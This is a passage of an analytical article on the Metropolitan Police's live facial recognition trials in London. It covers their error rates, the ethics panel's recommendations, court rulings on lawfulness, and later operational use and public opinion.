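This looks like a good trade-off, though that judgement is based on very few cases. The threshold did not apply to the handheld devices, so an officer could still have seen the schoolboy's match on the screen and stopped him.

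### The Met's response

The Met saw a draft of the Essex report and chose not to use its right of reply. When the report came out in July 2019, Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball said the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative ...". The Register's *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition tech not only crap* (2019) printed the statement at length. Ball said the Met had a legal basis for the pilot, which the researchers doubted, and had taken legal advice throughout. He said the force would look at the question again after a court ruled on a challenge to South Wales Police. He also said the public would expect the force to try new ways of fighting crime, and that the deployments had been "successful in identifying wanted offenders".

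That last claim is true, but the success was modest. Over six deployments, correct alerts led to seven arrests, one of them for an offence that would probably not have put the man on the watchlist. Ball did not say how many arrests the same officers might have made by looking for wanted people in the usual ways, and the trials included no comparison from which he could have estimated the number.

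Ball stressed to Davies that a human always made the final decision to approach someone. This was true, and human checks prevented some mistaken stops. But officers tried to stop 26 of the 42 people the system flagged, and most of those whose identity they checked were the wrong person. At Romford, involving more officers in the decision led to more stops.

The Met preferred to divide errors by the number of faces scanned, which put the error rate for the six deployments at 0.1%, according to Thompson. He does not give the number of faces or say whether the Met counted all 34 unconfirmed alerts as errors or only the 14 that checks had disproved. A rate of 0.1% would imply roughly 34,000 faces if it counted all 34, or 14,000 if it counted only the 14.

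## What the ethics panel and the police concluded

The panel's interim report of 20 July 2018 set out what the Met should do before any further trial, but did not call for the trials to end. The Met held another trial six days later.

The panel's main concern was the legal basis for LFR. No statute explicitly authorised police to use it and no national commissioner was in charge of it, so the panel asked the force to publish its own view of the legal position before any further trials. The Met did so three days before the next trial. Fussey and Murray note that its "legal mandate" is dated 23 July 2018, after five deployments had taken place. They could not tell whether an earlier version existed. If none did, they argue, the force had no way to make sure those five deployments were lawful.

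The panel also wanted the Met to make information about the trials easy to find, avoid sites that might suggest bias against particular communities, and tell Londoners what questions the trials would answer and why the public had to take part. According to the Mayor of London, Commander Ivan Balhatchet replied that the force had carried out some of the recommendations and would finish the rest by the end of July. Balhatchet also accepted that there was "currently no specific legal framework" for the technology.

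### Why not test it on volunteers first?

The panel questioned whether the Met had needed to involve the public. If the aim was to learn how well the software could pick people out of a crowd, the force could have staged a crowd of people who had agreed to take part, which would have given it baseline rates for false alerts and missed faces. If the Met thought it needed natural conditions, it should have exhausted simulated ones first, and it had never told the public that it had done so. The panel accepted that the trials had produced useful knowledge, but thought it had been "bought at the price of some public disquiet".

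In April 2019, after all ten public deployments, the Met ran a test with a watchlist made up only of volunteers. Members of its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that the test offered only limited lessons for policing, because findings from an artificial setting were hard to apply to real operations.

The Met's reply is partly right, since a staged crowd would not have revealed that radios failed at the wrong moment, or that officers with handheld devices would override the control room. But the Met had not planned its trials around such questions. Fussey and Murray found that its methodology document dealt mainly with technical performance, and that there was no clear plan for judging whether LFR was useful to the police. A volunteer test measures technical performance well, so the Met's reply doesn't explain why volunteer testing came last.

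Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, thought public trials could be justified if the police designed them carefully to fill gaps in the evidence and published the results for outside review. He told a parliamentary committee in March 2019 that the Met's trials could have been called "slightly haphazard" at first but had improved.

### Research subjects or suspects

Much of what the panel asked for resembles the rules for research on people, who are told a study's purpose and can refuse to take part without penalty. In particular, the panel said the Met should tell Londoners that it would not treat declining a scan as grounds for suspicion.

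This was hard to combine with a live police operation. Fussey and Murray point out that someone who avoids the cameras is, in research terms, exercising a right not to take part, but an officer looking for wanted people may find it suspicious. At Stratford, officers were still told in briefings that turning back was not suspicious in itself. By Romford the Met had weakened its public assurance on this point, and half of the people arrested there on the first day had attracted attention by avoiding the cameras. City Hall later said that the force had incorporated the panel's interim recommendations, but on this point the force had moved away from the panel's advice.

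### The final report, May 2019

The panel commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners for its final report. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) gives the main results. Just over 57% found police use of LFR acceptable, and about 83% found it acceptable when used to search for serious offenders. Half thought it would make them feel safer, while more than a third were concerned about privacy. Younger people and those with darker skin were less accepting, according to Biometric Update's *Ethics panel sets criteria for London police use of live facial recognition*.

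Public support therefore depended a lot on who the police were looking for. The 83% is relevant to Soho and Romford, where the watchlists were for people wanted over violence, but much less so to Remembrance Sunday, where those listed were apparently not wanted for anything. Balhatchet said in Police Professional's *New framework sets out conditions for facial recognition deployment* that the Met was pleased with the majority support, but accepted that views differed between communities.

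The panel recommended that police use LFR only if they could meet five conditions:

1. The benefit to public safety is great enough to outweigh any public distrust.
2. There is evidence that the technology will not lead to gender or racial bias in policing.
3. The police assess and authorise each deployment as necessary and proportionate for a specific purpose.
4. Operators receive training in the risks and understand that they are accountable.
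5. The Met and MOPAC both develop strict guidelines that balance the benefits against the intrusion.

The panel also advised against further trials until the Met had reviewed two technical evaluations and was confident that it could meet the conditions, which left the force to judge its own readiness. The panel concluded that the ethical issues were important but did "not amount to reasons not to use LFR at all".

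### The Met's own evaluation

The Met evaluated the trials with the National Physical Laboratory, and the results came out in 2020. The cameras scanned roughly 180,000 faces in about 69 hours. Officers spoke to 27 people because of alerts, confirmed 10 alerts as correct, and made nine arrests or took other action.

These totals mostly fit the other records. There were eight correct matches at Romford and Soho and one each at the 2017 Carnival and Remembrance Sunday, which makes 10. The nine "arrests or other actions" are probably the seven arrests that followed correct alerts at Soho and Romford, plus the two earlier cases, which were not arrests. The total of 27 looks slightly low. Fussey and Murray counted 22 completed checks, which leaves five for the earlier deployments, but accounts of the 2017 events suggest about seven.

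Of the 27 people, 17 (63%) were the wrong person. Working out an error rate for all 150 alerts takes more assumptions, because officers never checked many of them:

| What happened to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as correct | 10 |
| Counted as false in the Met's figures for the first three deployments | 102 |
| Disproved by an identity check in the last six | 14 |
| Rejected by officers, lost in the crowd or left out of the Essex analysis | 24 |

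If all 24 unverified alerts were false, 140 of the 150 alerts were wrong, or 93%. If all 24 were correct, 116 were wrong, or 77%. Neither extreme is quite right, because at least one of the 24 was correct (the 15-year-old at Romford walking past a second time) and some of the others were plainly false. The 102 are also less certain than they look, since officers had stopped only a few of those people and judged the rest by eye.

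Under the same two assumptions, dividing the number of false alerts by 180,000 faces gives a rate of 0.06% to 0.08%, or roughly one person in 1,300 to 1,550. This is within the 0.1% that the College of Policing now suggests. But if the Met's separate figure of 0.1% for the last six deployments is right, those deployments account for no more than about 34,000 of the faces. In that case, the rate for the whole series mostly reflects the big early events and the older software.

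The 72% recognition rate that Mansfield cites for earlier versions probably comes from the blue-list tests. At that rate, a listed person would have more than a one in four chance of walking past the cameras unrecognised.

The evaluation was much weaker on race, with poor evidence of whether the system treated ethnic groups equally. Passers-by had not stated their ethnicity, so police guessed it from their appearance. At the 2017 Carnival, officers had said they would not record ethnicity at all.

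### Did the trials show any benefit?

In a 2025 paper, Karen Yeung of Birmingham Law School and Wenlong Li of Zhejiang University compared the London trials with those in South Wales, Berlin and Nice. They concluded that none had produced clear evidence that LFR improved the police's ability to find and arrest suspects. They particularly criticised the Met's claim in its evaluation that LFR would help the force "stop dangerous people and make London safer", because they could find no evidence for how it reached this conclusion. Computer Weekly summarises the paper in *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*.

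The criticism seems fair, since the Met did not use the trials to compare facial recognition with ordinary searches for wanted people, or to measure the deterrence and reassurance it also claimed.

The Met had the blue list to measure how many listed people the system missed, although it could not measure this for the real watchlist. Yeung and Li therefore go too far when they argue that operational trials could not measure these misses and that the results were not a test of the software's accuracy.

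The volunteer trials also had problems. Only eight people took part in Nice. In Berlin, ordinary passengers mixed with the volunteers, who had not been told everything the organisers were recording about them. Yeung and Li don't present these trials as a complete model, because neither tested what happens after an alert, when an officer has to decide whether to approach someone.

They add that an alert alone does not give an officer reasonable suspicion. Police in England and Wales can ask a person questions, but without reasonable suspicion the person does not have to answer. The tendency to stop people, which Fussey and Murray called a "presumption to intervene", could therefore cause legal as well as practical problems.

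The Met told Computer Weekly that its use of LFR was lawful and proportionate. It conceded that "early operational testing of LFR in 2016 to 2020 was limited", and said this was why it had commissioned independent testing from the National Physical Laboratory. It also pointed to more than 1,300 arrests since the start of 2024. Those arrests are relevant to whether the police should use LFR now, but they came after the Met had decided to adopt it.

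### Whether the trials were lawful

Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. Their argument starts from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Police may interfere with this right only if they act in accordance with the law, have a legitimate aim, and do no more than is necessary in a democratic society. Nobody seriously disputed that catching criminals was a legitimate aim.

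The police act "in accordance with the law" only if a law authorises what they do, people can foresee how they will use the power, and there are safeguards against arbitrary use. The Met cited several Acts, but Fussey and Murray found that most of them only regulated LFR or dealt with access to information. The two remaining possible sources of authority were a section of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 about a code of practice for surveillance cameras, and the common law, which gives police general duties such as preserving order and preventing crime.

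They doubted that either was specific enough. The UK Supreme Court had said in an earlier case that the police's common law power to collect information did not cover "intrusive methods". That power would therefore not cover LFR if scanning every face in a street is intrusive. The Met classed LFR as non-intrusive, but Fussey and Murray disagreed.

On necessity, they found no document in which the Met had properly considered alternatives or said how serious an offence had to be to put someone on a watchlist. Even "wanted" was ambiguous, because in the assessment for Hull it could include a suspect for whom no court had issued a warrant, as long as a police inspector had reviewed the case.

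The first real test of these arguments was a case against South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the force's cameras had scanned him at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. The journalist James Ball (2026) explains in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that Bridges lost at first but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The judges held that the interference with his privacy was not in accordance with the law, because the force's policy was too vague about who could be on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras. They also found that the force had not done enough to guard against racial and gender bias and had fallen short of data protection requirements.

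The ruling did not cover the Met, but it supports Fussey and Murray's prediction. The Met had used the same kind of software under the same general powers, with watchlist criteria at least as loose. However, the court did not accept that police needed a new Act of Parliament. A sufficiently clear police policy could be enough, a standard that disappointed campaigners and was less demanding than the explicit legal authority Fussey and Murray had wanted.

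In April 2026 the High Court decided that the Met now has such a policy. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch had challenged the version the force adopted in September 2024. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), this policy allows LFR only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorise each use and consider its effect on people's rights. The judges found these limits materially different from the rules that had failed in the South Wales case.

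The judgment covers only the 2024 policy, so it doesn't show that the trials were lawful. It also leaves much about current practice undecided, because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached equality law. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) examines these open questions.

Thompson's experience shows why they matter. In February 2024 the system wrongly matched him to a photograph of his brother, and officers near London Bridge threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. This happened before the Met adopted the policy the court approved, but a clear rule about where to put cameras would not have prevented the incident.

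### Back on the streets

The Met announced in January 2020 that it would start using LFR operationally, without waiting for the South Wales appeal. Early results were similar to those of the trials. According to Big Brother Watch, the cameras at Oxford Circus that February scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The false alerts amounted to 0.08% of faces scanned and 88% of all alerts.

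The Met does not appear to have met all five of the panel's conditions by then. The clearest failure was on bias, because the evaluation had relied on guesses about ethnicity. The National Physical Laboratory's *Equitability study* (2023) records that the Home Office awarded money for a proper test only in August 2021. That test was Mansfield's study, which found a significant ethnic imbalance in false alerts only at thresholds below 0.6. The evidence the panel had asked for came three years after the Met returned to using the system, and it covered a newer version of the software.

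Mansfield also told MPs he believed police did not use the settings at which the imbalance appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. That may have been true by 2023, but the six deployments Fussey observed used a threshold lower than any of those settings.

The Met has made more progress on training and guidelines. Officers who respond to alerts get special training, and at least one experienced operator attends every deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. The 2024 policy requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality for each deployment, as the panel wanted. The panel set no figure for judging whether the benefits outweigh public distrust.

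The case for a benefit is stronger than it was in 2019. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports more than 1,400 arrests, with over 1,000 people charged or cautioned. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls. Ball reports that a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon led to another 173 arrests. These figures don't show how many of those people the police would have caught without the technology.

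The 10 false alerts that year came from more than three million faces, and eight of them involved black people. The Met told the BBC that this imbalance came from a very small sample and was not statistically significant. That claim is surprising, because even if 40% of the people scanned had been black, far above their share of London's population, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve black people by chance only about once in 80 times.

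The imbalance may come from the make-up of the watchlist rather than from the software. Fussey and Murray cite American tests in which false matches were more common between people from the same demographic group. A watchlist with a high proportion of black people could therefore produce more false alerts for black passers-by, even if the algorithm worked equally well for everyone. In that case a better algorithm would not remove the imbalance, and the Met would need to look at how it chooses its watchlists and locations.

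In a MOPAC survey in late 2024, 84% of respondents supported using LFR to find serious offenders, people wanted by the courts and people at risk, almost the same as the panel's 83% five years earlier. But both questions named the most popular uses. Jaffer's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports a poll in which 72% of Londoners wanted the public to have a say in how the police use it. Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a survey showing that scepticism had grown by 8% in a year.

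Police use of LFR is expanding, although there is still no Act of Parliament on it. The London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* reports that the government was consulting on facial recognition in February 2026, when Garbett called for a law that would limit LFR to the most serious crimes and ban private companies from using it. Thirteen police forces in England and Wales were using or testing the technology when the government announced 40 more camera vans, according to GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*.
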